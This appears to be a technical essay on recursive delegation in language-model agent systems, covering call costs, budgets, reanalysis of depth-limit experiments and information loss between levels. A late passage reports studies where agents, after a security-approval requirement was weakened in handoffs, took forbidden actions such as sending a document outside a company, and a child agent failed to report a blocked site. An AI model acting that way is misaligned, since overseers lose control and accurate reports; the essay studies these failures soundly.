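| 2 | 111 | 2,220 seconds | 60 seconds | $2.22 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 22,220 seconds | 80 seconds | $22.22 |

At depth 3, running the calls in parallel cuts the wait from more than six hours to 80 seconds. But it doesn't reduce the bill, because the system still makes every call.

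Few systems can run 1,000 calls at once. At Claude Code's default limit of 20, the 1,000 calls at the bottom of the tree need 50 rounds. The whole tree then takes about 1,140 seconds, or 19 minutes, if waiting parents don't count toward the limit. If they do count, the tree can get stuck, because the ten agents at depth 1 and the first ten at depth 2 reach the limit before any agent at depth 3 can start. Claude Code then returns an error with an instruction not to retry, so the agents would have to do the remaining work themselves.

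Slow calls matter more in a large tree, because a parent usually has to wait for its slowest child. Suppose one call in a hundred takes 200 seconds instead of 20. The chance of at least one slow call is just under 10% among ten children, but more than 99.99% among the 1,000 calls at the bottom of the depth-3 tree. The fully parallel run will therefore almost certainly take at least 260 seconds instead of 80.

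Real agents don't follow such a regular pattern, but measurements also show that delegation is expensive. Xiang and colleagues adapted Codex so that its agents could delegate recursively, and ran it on SWE-Milestone, a set of long programming projects with 98 milestones. All the systems below used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| System | Milestones completed | Tokens | Average input per request | Cost |
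|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Codex | 14 | 1,072 million | 131,200 tokens | $681.22 |
| Codex with recursive subagents | 17 | 2,140 million | 65,300 tokens | $1,749.73 |
| Codex with Spine | 19 | 641 million | 72,300 tokens | $460.77 |

Recursive delegation halved the average input because each agent saw only its own part of the work. But the system made 32,650 requests, three quarters of them from child agents, and used twice as many tokens as plain Codex. Three more milestones cost an extra $1,069. In one milestone, the parent tried 14 times to start a child, hit the cap on open agents three times, and made 12 calls just to wait for results.

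Spine, their own system, nests subtasks mostly without extra agents. One agent marks the start of a subtask, does the work itself, and marks the end. The program then replaces the details with a short result. Subtasks can contain further subtasks, and 72.6% of the requests with a recorded depth came from below the first level. When Xiang and colleagues allowed only one level of subtasks on three of the projects, costs rose by 16% to 24% and scores fell.

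Extra levels therefore don't have to raise the cost. In Spine they lowered it, because the agent carried less finished work from one request to the next. But Spine's levels aren't levels in HCH's sense, because the agent that begins a subtask still has the unfinished parent task in its context, whereas a node in HCH starts with only its question.

### Paying to read the same text

The compute a tree uses depends on the length of the prompts as well as the number of calls. Dividing a document among children adds little reading. If the children at each level split the text without overlap, the calls at that level together read it at most once. A tree of depth 3 has four levels, counting the root, so its calls read the document at most four times in total.

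Every node needs its own copy of any shared text. If the common instructions and background take up 20,000 tokens, the 1,111 nodes of the ten-way tree read about 22 million tokens in total, on top of their own questions. Lumer and Paul identify repeated reading of the shared document as the main recurring cost of their harness, but they didn't measure it. Claude Code gives most subagents a copy of the project's instruction files. Its built-in search and planning agents start without them, which Anthropic says keeps research fast and inexpensive.

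Prompt caching makes the repeated reading cheaper. When a model reads a prompt, it computes internal values for each token. A provider can store these values and reuse them for another prompt that begins with exactly the same text. The shared material therefore has to come first and the individual question last. If two prompts differ near the beginning, the provider can't reuse the stored values for anything after that point, even if the remaining text is identical.

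If a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, the 22 million tokens cost about as much as 2.2 million uncached ones, but the bill still grows with the number of nodes. In a ten-way tree, a tenfold discount on shared text offsets the cost of one extra level of reading. Lumer and Paul cite earlier work in which caching cut the token cost of long agent tasks by up to 80%, a fivefold reduction that wouldn't offset even one level.

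Separate agents can also make caching less effective if their prompts begin differently. In the test by Xiang and colleagues, plain Codex cost about 64 cents per million tokens and the recursive version about 82 cents. The difference could come from less reuse of cached text or from a larger share of output, which usually costs more than input.

### Reusing answers

A system can skip a call if another node has already answered the same question. If a tree compares ten cars and every branch needs the price of fuel, one answer can serve all ten. The program keeps a table of questions and answers and checks it before starting a call. The number of calls then depends on the number of different questions instead of the number of nodes. The enormous tree in Yang and colleagues' proof would shrink in the same way.

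Weak HCH permits this kind of reuse because a person who receives an identical question under identical conditions gives the same answer. Reuse is harder in practical systems because models rarely word a question exactly the same way twice, and a program that matches questions by meaning may confuse two that differ in an important detail. The right answer can also change during the work. The answer to "Do the tests pass?" may be yes before an edit and no after it, so the table must record which version of the files each answer refers to.

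Isolation between agents also prevents reuse. Lumer and Paul gave sibling subagents no shared memory and no way to communicate. This keeps one agent's mistakes out of another's context, but two agents with the same problem must each solve it from scratch.

### Budgets that stop runaway calls

Limiting depth doesn't cap the bill, because even at depth 1 the root can start any number of children. A cap on simultaneous agents only spreads the calls over a longer time, and Anthropic sets no limit on the total number of subagents in a Claude Code session.

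Time limits have a similar gap. The May documentation for Codex describes a batch tool that starts one worker for each row of a table and by default stops any worker after 1,800 seconds. With six workers at a time, processing a table of 1,000 rows could still take three and a half days.

A total budget that parents divide among their children, as in Ought's scheme, closes the gap. Suppose the root has 1,000 calls. It uses one itself and gives 99 to each of ten children. Each child uses one and gives nine to each of ten grandchildren, which can each start eight more agents. The tree stops at depth 3 after 911 calls, even without a depth limit. But a parent must divide the budget before it is clear which subquestions are difficult, so one branch may run out while another has calls to spare.

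A shared pool avoids that problem. Codex can apply one token budget to an agent and all its children, according to *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide to the June release. A difficult branch can then use tokens the others leave, but a branch that keeps delegating without progress can use up the whole budget before its siblings start.

When a budget runs out, the parent also needs a signal that the answer is incomplete. Otherwise it could treat a partial count as the total. Claude Code marks a subagent's output as partial if the subagent reaches its turn limit, and the parent can then resume the subagent.

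## What happened when the depth limit was raised

Few researchers have published scores for one self-calling system at several depth limits. In March 2026, Wang compared limits of 1 and 2 in *Think, But Don't Overthink* and concluded that depth 2 "breaks current models". Zhang and colleagues tested limits from 0 to 3 on two other models in the May 2026 version of their paper on the RLM. One model generally did better with higher limits, while the other got worse on some tasks and much better on one.

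### Four tasks and two models

The first system had GPT-5 at the root and GPT-5-mini below it. The second was closer to HCH because it used one model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B coding model, at every level. In the GPT-5 system, raising the depth limit from 1 to 2 let GPT-5-mini run its own programming sessions and delegate further.

Zhang and colleagues used four tasks:

- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about software projects of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.
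- BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. Each of the 150 questions came with 1,000 documents, or 6 to 11 million tokens.
- OOLONG had 50 questions about lists of 131,000 tokens. Each line of a list is a general-knowledge question from some user, and the categories are kinds of answer, such as a place or a number.
- OOLONG-Pairs had 20 questions about lists of 32,000 tokens. A typical one asks for every pair of users who both asked about a number or a place.

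The number of CodeQA questions isn't reported, but every score is an even percentage, which fits a set of 50. The OOLONG-Pairs score is F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the model listed. The average cost per question is in brackets.

| Model and depth limit | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without an RLM | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
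| GPT-5, limit 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| GPT-5, limit 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| GPT-5, limit 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| GPT-5, limit 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
| Qwen3-Coder without an RLM | 20.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 36.0 ($0.06) | 0.1 ($0.05) |
| Qwen3-Coder, limit 0 | 66.0 ($0.18) | 46.0 ($0.82) | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
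| Qwen3-Coder, limit 1 | 56.0 ($0.92) | 44.7 ($0.84) | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
| Qwen3-Coder, limit 2 | 54.0 ($1.88) | 68.0 ($1.05) | 26.0 ($1.03) | 19.0 ($1.61) |
| Qwen3-Coder, limit 3 | 44.0 ($1.65) | 68.7 ($1.10) | 32.0 ($0.80) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

The plain models scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit in their context windows. Letting a model access the text through code solves most of that problem even without sub-calls. GPT-5 scored 88% this way, at a depth limit of 0. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94% with GPT-5 when Zhang and colleagues put the documents in a file for it.

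Sub-calls helped GPT-5 most on the two OOLONG tasks, which require judging the meaning of nearly every line. Raising the depth limit from 0 to 1 added 20 points on OOLONG and 14 on OOLONG-Pairs. Without sub-calls, the models searched for keywords instead.

Beyond limit 1, GPT-5 improved clearly only on OOLONG-Pairs, where its score rose from 58.0 to 65.5 and then 76.0. Its BrowseComp-Plus scores at limits 1, 2 and 3 correspond to 137, 138 and 138 correct answers out of 150. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5 scored 56.5, 66.8, 70.0 and 71.0 as the limit rose from 0 to 3. Qwen3-Coder's average fell from 43.2 to 43.0, 41.8 and 41.5, but between limits 1 and 2 the model gained 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus and lost 22 on OOLONG.

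Models can solve OOLONG-Pairs without examining every pair, so the rise in scores doesn't show that a quadratic task needs deeper trees. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, Qwen3-Coder used sub-calls to categorize 787 questions, and ordinary code then found 131 matching users and built all the pairs. With this method, the number of judgments grows only in proportion to the length of the list, but a mistake about one user affects every pair that includes that user. If 100 users match and the model misses ten of them, it finds only about 81% of the pairs. Deeper calls may have helped GPT-5-mini categorize the lines more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurate the categories were at each depth limit.

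### Which differences are larger than chance

If a model gets 56% of 50 questions right, the standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 50), or about 7 points. This is the typical gap between the measured score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so a gap of less than 20 points could easily be due to chance.

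Here are rough standard errors for the largest changes, treating the results at different limits as independent:

| Comparison | Change in points | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on OOLONG, limit 0 to 1 | +20.0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, limit 0 to 3 | +32.1 | at most 14.6 |
| GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, limit 1 to 3 | +18.0 | at most 14.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA, limit 0 to 3 | −22.0 | 9.7 |
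| Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA, limit 1 to 3 | −12.0 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder on OOLONG, limit 1 to 2 | −22.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp-Plus, limit 1 to 2 | +23.3 | 5.6 |

Qwen3-Coder's gain on BrowseComp-Plus, from 67 to 102 correct answers, is more than four standard errors and almost certainly real. Its loss on OOLONG is a little over two standard errors. Across the eight comparisons between depth limits 1 and 2 (two models on four tasks), the chance of at least one difference that large by luck is about one in six.

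CodeQA scores fell from 66 at depth limit 0 to 56, 54 and 44 at limits 1, 2 and 3. Most of the evidence for a steady decline depends on the score at limit 0, and the 12 points lost between limits 1 and 3 could be chance.

For GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, the table gives only an upper bound on the error, because the true error depends on how much the F1 scores varied between questions. All 20 questions also use the same six categories and have a similar form, so a consistent strength or weakness in labelling could raise or lower all the scores together.

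The models answered the same questions at every limit, so comparing the results question by question could detect smaller differences than these estimates can. Running each question several times would also help. Zhang and colleagues report the spread of the costs but not of the scores.

### The prompt and the depth actually reached

Raising the depth limit also changed the prompt. At limit 1, the prompt describes one function for sub-calls, which sends text to a plain model. Above limit 1, it also describes a second function, which starts a full RLM with its own session. The longer prompt explains when to use each function and includes an example that hands 500 documents to a child RLM. Any difference between limits 1 and 2 could therefore come from the new advice, the extra level of recursion, or both.

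The comparison between limits 2 and 3 is the cleaner one because the printed prompt stays the same. GPT-5's scores changed by −8.0, 0, +1.5 and +10.5 points on the four tasks, and Qwen3-Coder's by −10.0, +0.7, +6.0 and +2.1. None of these changes is much larger than one standard error, so the experiment gives no firm evidence that a third level helped or hurt either model.

The model also decides whether to use the second function. The prompt describes it as slower and more expensive, and recommends the plain call for simple jobs such as summarizing or extracting facts. At the limit, a request for another RLM automatically becomes a plain call. A run with a limit of 3 can therefore have the same shape as a run with a limit of 1, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

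This makes the averages hard to interpret. If only one run in five went below the first level and the others were unaffected, a 10-point gain in the average would mean a 50-point gain in those runs. GPT-5's flat results on BrowseComp-Plus may mean that deeper calls made no difference, or that GPT-5 hardly ever made them.

### Why Qwen3-Coder did worse on some tasks

Zhang and colleagues blame Qwen3-Coder's losses on faulty code. Above limit 1, a child can also write programs, so a syntax error can make it fail and leave the parent with a bad answer or none. At limit 1, Qwen3-Coder made syntax errors far more often than GPT-5, even when its final answer was right.

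Zhang and colleagues found other mistakes in handling the session when they collected Qwen3-Coder's runs to train a smaller model. Qwen3-Coder misused the marker for a final answer in 16% of turns and incorrectly tried to return a stored variable in 13%. Each child RLM adds another session in which such mistakes can happen.

In one run on OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder had the correct answer in a variable after its first step, provided the sub-calls had categorized the lines correctly. It checked that answer repeatedly, then rebuilt it five times with new sub-calls. When it finally had to return a result, it wrote out a different, wrong answer instead of using the variable. The run cost $1.12. This happened at a depth limit of 1, so a model can check its work excessively even without deeper recursion.

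Qwen3-Coder also tended to make far too many calls. It launched thousands for basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its prompt. Even with the warning, its correct runs on OOLONG averaged about 500 sub-calls. A model with this habit has many more chances to make a coding mistake if it starts full sessions where plain calls would do.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues counted syntax errors only at limit 1, so they didn't show that the errors multiplied at limits 2 and 3. Syntax errors also can't explain why the same model improved so much on BrowseComp-Plus.

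The size of the input might explain that gain. According to the prompt, a plain call can take about 500,000 characters. The documents for a typical BrowseComp-Plus question with 8 million tokens total around 32 million characters, so reading them all would take more than 60 full calls. A child RLM can hold hundreds of documents in a variable and search them with code before reading any. The gain may therefore have come from the children's ability to search, whether or not they had children of their own. Researchers could test this by giving the children a session but not letting them make any calls.

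### Costs without a steady rise

By the earlier calculation, each added level of a full ten-way tree multiplies the cost by ten. The measured costs did not grow that fast. Between limits 1 and 2, the average cost never tripled, and for GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus it fell from $0.99 to $0.55. Qwen3-Coder's costs rose on all four tasks between those limits, then fell on two of them at limit 3.

The limits allowed deeper trees, but the models didn't fill them. A child that solves its part well can also make a retry by the root unnecessary. The average costs are unreliable because a few runs cost far more than the rest. On OOLONG at limit 2, GPT-5's average cost was $1.10 with a standard deviation of $3.25, so with 50 runs that average has a standard error of about $0.46. The fall to $0.51 at limit 3 could be chance.

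The cost figures may also contain a copying error. For GPT-5 at limit 3, Zhang and colleagues report the same mean and standard deviation for OOLONG and BrowseComp-Plus, even though one benchmark's inputs are at least 45 times as long as the other's.

### Wang's reproduction

Wang's reproduction was based on an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' RLM paper, which left deeper recursion to future work. Wang tested DeepSeek v3.2, an open-weight model, and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Each was run as a plain model, as an RLM with a depth limit of 1, and as an RLM with a depth limit of 2. Wang did not run an RLM without sub-calls, which would have shown the effect of the programming session alone.

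The two tests were the single-needle task from RULER and the same part of OOLONG that Zhang and colleagues used. Each score comes from one run on 20 questions:

| Test | Model | Plain model | RLM, limit 1 | RLM, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Needle | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

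Raising the depth limit made the systems much slower. On the needle task, DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds as a plain model, 89.3 seconds at limit 1 and 344.5 seconds at limit 2. Kimi K2 took 545.5 seconds per question at limit 2.

Wang attributes the lower scores to "overthinking" and describes three ways in which runs failed:

1. The model lost track of the text. When asked for the magic numbers in a document, DeepSeek answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics, which describe unusually stable atomic nuclei.
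2. The model confused the programming session with its reply to the user. Kimi K2 had counted five abbreviations, but it returned a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself.
3. The model kept explaining and checking. On one OOLONG question, DeepSeek spent 741.5 seconds labelling items one by one and writing up each step, then failed to give its answer in the required form.

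The second and third failures don't depend on depth. Wang's example of returned code comes from a run with a depth limit of 1, and Qwen3-Coder's endless checking in the other study also happened at that limit. DeepSeek went beyond the required format even as a plain model.

### Problems with the overthinking conclusion

With 20 questions per score, chance can produce large gaps. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. That probability is about 0.45 for DeepSeek's needle scores of 85% and 70%, or 17 and 14 correct answers. It is about 0.02 for the fall from 100% to 70%, which is harder to attribute to chance, but that fall reflects both the change from a plain model to an RLM and the increase in the limit from 1 to 2.

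Even the fall in Kimi K2's OOLONG score from 86.6 to 60.0 has a p-value of about 0.16, if the scores represent 17 and 12 correct answers. Across both models and both tests, average accuracy was 69.3% at limit 1 and 62.2% at limit 2, a gap of about one standard error. Wang acknowledges the lack of repeated runs but argues that the effects are large enough for the conclusions to hold. That argument is stronger for the running times than for the accuracy lost at limit 2.

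DeepSeek's zero on OOLONG is misleading too. Wang reports in an appendix that the plain model had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of a line in the required form. The rise from 0 to 42.1 is therefore a poor measure of how much recursion improved the model's reasoning, though it does show that the RLM more often gave answers the grading program accepted.

The printed scoring formula doesn't match the scores either. It gives a quarter of a mark to a count that is wrong by one and nothing to a larger error, so an average over 20 questions would have to be a multiple of 1.25 points, and neither 42.1 nor 86.6 is. Both scores fit a rule that multiplies the mark by 0.75 for each unit of error. Under that rule, DeepSeek probably got eight questions fully right at limit 1 and six at limit 2. Chance would produce that difference about three times in four.

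The nuclear physics answer may have come from a faulty question. RULER's needle is a sentence that gives a "special magic number" for a particular word, and the question is supposed to repeat that word. The question Wang quotes asks for the magic numbers "for unknown", perhaps because the program failed to find the word and inserted "unknown" instead.

Such a fault would hurt an RLM much more than a plain model. The plain model has the whole text in its context and can report the only magic number in it. An RLM has to search the text, and a search for "unknown" would miss the needle. If all 20 questions had the same fault, the statistically strongest result in the study, the fall from 100% to 70%, would be largely due to bad questions. Wang published the code and data, so other researchers could check the prompts and repeat the test.

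The OOLONG lists were also shorter than those in the original experiment. Wang took the first 20 questions with lists of 1,024 to 65,536 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues used lists of 131,000 tokens. The quoted runs suggest that some lists were near the bottom of Wang's range, as one run includes a tally of four abbreviations and three entities. At the density of the 32,000-token list with 787 lines, a list of 1,024 tokens would have about 25 lines, which a plain model can read at once. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, an RLM consistently beat plain GPT-5 only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens.

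On the needle task, DeepSeek's average token use fell from 25,200 at limit 1 to 20,100 at limit 2, while the running time nearly quadrupled. Wang's figures therefore don't support the claim that deeper recursion makes token use explode. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early and others got stuck in slow loops. The count might also have missed some tokens that child sessions used. Running time is a poor measure of extra thinking because it depends on how quickly the provider responds and whether calls run in parallel.

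Wang's runs may not have gone deeper than one level. According to the RLM developers' undated guide, *Using the RLM Client*, the depth setting was unfinished and the software supported only a limit of 1. A later code change by rawwerks and Zhang, *feat*, added the function that starts a child RLM, but Wang doesn't state which version of the code the experiment used. The longer running times suggest that the setting changed something, but checking whether any child started calls of its own would require the logs.

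In a separate software problem, all of Kimi K2's RLM runs failed at first because the program couldn't read answers that came with the model's private reasoning. Wang fixed this by removing the reasoning before the program looked for code and answers.

Other researchers had trouble with the same library. *π²* (2026), a study of training data for long inputs, tested version 0.1.1, which PyPI's *recent updates for rlms* (2026) lists on February 18, about two weeks before Wang's paper. More than half of the results were incomplete because the context overflowed, and *π²* warns against treating its comparison as fair. Low RLM scores from this period may reflect problems with the library as much as with the idea.

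### Later tests with one level

Later studies have mostly tested whether to use an RLM at all, so the effect of a second level remains unsettled. *DAR* (2026) tested an RLM on tasks that require a model to apply written rules. One supervisor could make up to 50 calls to workers, with the same model in both roles. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a task called Airline fell from 86.3% with direct prompting to 12.5% with the RLM. On tax problems with numerical answers, it fell from 69.2% to 11.4%.

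On a version of the tax test with a small fixed set of possible answers, GPT-5.1 hardly changed, going from 70.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3-Coder rose from 59.1% to 69.7%. Losses of more than 50 points from the first level of recursion are far larger than any loss Wang or Zhang and colleagues measured at the second. Someone comparing a plain model with a deep RLM could therefore attribute harm to depth when the RLM's basic design or software had already caused it.

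*SEER* (2026) also kept the limit at 1 when testing a small model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the RLM. The paper suggests that splitting one document into separate calls can break a chain of facts that runs through several passages. The documents in the test fit in a single context window, so the RLM had little to gain from splitting them.

The two depth experiments used only models from 2025. Later models write code more reliably, so Qwen3-Coder's syntax errors may not predict how well newer models would handle a second level.

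### Better subquestions at the same depth

How a model divides its task can matter even when the depth stays the same. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the examples in GPT-5's prompt on OOLONG. Complete examples of RLM runs improved both the model's first split of the task and its final score, even when the examples were unrelated to OOLONG. Models often recovered from a bad first split, but a good one made success more likely.

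Training can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 of Qwen3-Coder's runs on other tasks. Its RLM scores rose by a median of 28.3% over the four tasks, with the depth limit still at 1.

The largest effect appeared on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of smaller problems that depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 these problems with and without an RLM, and with and without hints on how to divide them:

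| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with hints | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 1, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Math | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

The hints told the root to start by asking a sub-call for a plan. The plan gives the exact wording of each smaller problem and lists which other problems must be answered first. The root sends out every problem that is ready, waits for the answers, and copies them into the next round of questions. A chain of ten dependent problems takes ten rounds but only one level of calls, because the root carries each answer from one call to the next.

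This plan raised the RLM's overall score by 15 points without adding a level. Besides improving the subquestions, the hints instructed the root to check each answer before using it, for example by asking again in different words, and to leave all the solving to sub-calls. Without hints, the root could try to solve the problems in code, which may explain the RLM's poor scores in math and computer science.

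The same kind of advice lowered GPT-5.2's overall score when the model worked without an RLM. It had to solve every part within a single line of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues found that it often got confused on the more program-like problems. The exception was math, where GPT-5.2 with hints scored 37.0 on its own, compared with 32.0 for the RLM.

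## How information is lost between levels

Context can be lost whenever a parent delegates a problem or a child returns an answer, because the child receives only what its parent wrote and the parent gets back only what the child returned. The wording of each subproblem therefore matters, and the hints that helped GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini made it write down the exact wording of every subproblem before delegating any of them. In the basic model of Yang and colleagues, the parent doesn't even keep its own subquestion, so it has an answer but no record of the question.

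### A missing date

Suppose a charity repairs bicycles at two workshops, and each workshop records some jobs on paper cards and others in an online booking system. The root must find out how many bicycles the charity repaired in March. It asks one child about the north workshop and another about the south, and each child asks one grandchild about the cards and another about the bookings.

| Node | Question it received | Its answer | True figure for March |
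|---|---|---|---|
| Root | How many bicycles did we repair in March? | 64 | 42 |
| North | How many did the north workshop repair in March? | 45 | 23 |
| North cards | How many repairs do the north cards show for March? | 14 | 14 |
| North bookings | How many repairs do the north bookings show? | 31 | 9 |
| South | How many did the south workshop repair in March? | 19 | 19 |
| South cards | How many repairs do the south cards show for March? | 12 | 12 |
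| South bookings | How many repairs do the south bookings show for March? | 7 | 7 |

The north child left "for March" out of one question. The grandchild that received it counted all 31 repairs in the bookings, which correctly answers the question as written, and every addition above it is also correct. Checking each grandchild's count against its question would reveal no mistake. The root receives only 45 and 19, which look reasonable, and only the north child has seen both the date and the faulty question.

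*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 made a similar mistake. The model had to find the release years of several titles, including *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The parent asked a child about the Lord Huron song of that name, and the child correctly answered 2015. Here the parent added a wrong detail rather than dropping a right one. The prompt seems to have listed the titles without identifying them as books, so the best clue was the rest of the list, which the child never saw.

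### A simple model of handovers

Suppose a condition survives each handover with probability r, independently of the other handovers, and nobody can recover it once it is lost. It then reaches a node at depth d with probability rᵈ. For r = 0.9, that is 0.90 at depth 1, 0.81 at depth 2 and 0.73 at depth 3.

Those figures are for a single branch, but the total can be correct only if every branch receives the date. The bicycle tree has six downward handovers, so the chance that all six include the date is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

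The model overstates the loss if parents check their questions. If a parent rereads each question before sending it and catches 80% of omissions, the survival rate per handover rises from 0.9 to 0.98, and the chance of surviving three handovers rises from 0.73 to 0.94. A parent may also notice an odd answer and ask again.

A node can sometimes find the missing information itself. Xiang and colleagues describe a coding agent that inspected nine source files before a summary replaced its notes on them. It reread parts of seven files in its next response and returned to seven later. This took extra time and tokens, but the agent could recover the information because the files were still there.

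The chance of loss can also vary from one handover to the next. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed messages containing twelve facts each through six successive model calls. Each call saw only the previous message and had to restate all of it in a set format. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts through all six calls, and most of its losses occurred when it first converted the text. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format.

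The small model's results fit rᵈ when it wrote ordinary sentences under an instruction to keep every fact, but not when it wrote JSON, a format with labelled fields. In ordinary sentences, 96.2% of facts survived the first handover, so the formula predicts 79% after six, close to the actual 82%. In JSON, only 80% survived the first handover, so the formula predicts 26% after six, but 75% survived because the model copied most facts reliably once they were in labelled fields.

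The calls in Zeng's study only had to copy information, whereas a parent call in a tree has to select the information its child needs. Zeng cites another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation, and suggests that accuracy collapses this way when the stages transform the content.

Accurate copying may depend on an explicit instruction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier chain experiment without its instruction to pass information on "as accurately as possible". The content decayed about as much as when the agents were told to be inaccurate. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.079), though a larger test might find a significant difference.

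### What models lose in both directions

A requirement can stay in a message but no longer read as mandatory. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer finds that nobody has given the security approval needed to send a document outside the company. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next model tries to send the document. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this kind of loss "constraint drift" and notes that each agent may appear to comply while it happens.

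Sun and colleagues used only cases where the reviewer had correctly spotted the problem. When they passed the finding on directly, it always blocked the forbidden action. After compression over several stages, 97.2% of the handoffs no longer required approval before the action, and the final model chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases.

That is weaker evidence about depth than it looks, because a single model response simulated all the stages and the compression methods also differed in wording and format. In a separate comparison, an ordinary handoff weakened every requirement, so none was left intact for further stages to weaken.

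Sun and colleagues repaired damaged handoffs by restoring the full statement: the order to stop, which approval was missing, who could grant it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. A simple prompt to check for authorization cut them to 1.6% but didn't repair the handoffs, so a correct final action doesn't show that the information was passed on.

Doubts and reports of failure are most at risk of being lost as answers pass up the tree. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) followed information through 100 retellings by models and found that hedged language had a half-life of one retelling, while the claims it qualified often survived. "About 31, though some bookings may be duplicates" could easily reach the root as "31". Asking the last model to write for a human reader recovered almost nothing.

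Stojanovska and colleagues saw information about failures get lost in a single handover. One child agent couldn't open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. It didn't report this to its parent, which kept sending requests that ran into the same block. On items affected by sites refusing access, a single agent got about 73% right, compared with 54% when the model had to delegate. Telling child agents to report such failures helped only a little.

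Their wider comparison tested four models on four kinds of facts, with the same model as parent and child. On facts from before their training cutoffs, the models averaged 77% both when they worked alone and when they had to delegate. On newer facts, they averaged 75% alone and 66% with delegation. GPT-5 fell from 89% alone to 35% with delegation on recent economic growth figures, but the smallest model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, did better with delegation in six of eight tests. The parents couldn't search the web themselves, so they depended entirely on what their children sent back.

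Repeated summaries also lose information. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. One agent played eight rounds, or "lives", and kept its whole history. In another condition, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough room for all the rules of any game. All six models tested learned less in the chain. By the end, the chain had reached the single agent's level after about four lives.

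Liu then gave each new agent the complete record of earlier lives, and the loss disappeared, so changing agents did no harm in itself. In another version, the players still received only a 300-character note, but its writer could read the full record. With the stronger models, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was greatest. Most of the damage therefore came from summarizing earlier summaries. Instructions to record evidence or keep a structured list of findings made little difference.

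In a tree, a child condenses the grandchildren's reports and the root condenses the result, so information can be lost at each step. The risk is greatest when the evidence is spread across branches. Two grandchildren might each find one odd booking and leave it out, assuming it was a mistake, although the two together would have revealed a pattern.

### Remedies and their price

One protection is to show every node the root's question. Yang and colleagues call this prompt prefixing, because the root prompt comes before whatever the parent wrote. The grandchild with the bookings would then have seen "in March" despite the faulty subquestion. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a stronger version in Claude Code called a fork, a subagent that inherits everything in its parent's context.

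Prefixing shared text from the root prompt to every call means that every node must read it, and caching reduces the computation this takes but doesn't eliminate it. Prefixing also preserves only what the root prompt contained. If the north child learns that a red cross on a card means a cancelled job, it still has to pass that on itself.

More seriously, requiring every node to take in the root's question first would undermine the idea behind HCH, which is to break a problem too large for anyone into small, separate questions. A person can understand such a question quickly, and someone else can check the answer without studying the whole problem. With this requirement, the tree could handle only problems that fit in one node's time or context. Nodes could also no longer safely reuse answers from another tree, since the same subquestion might mean something different under another root.

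A parent can instead keep each subquestion beside its answer, which Yang and colleagues call question preservation. The north child would then see that "31" answered a question with no date, and could ask again. This takes up space in the parent's context and doesn't prevent the date from being left out. It helps only if the parent compares the subquestion with the question it was given.

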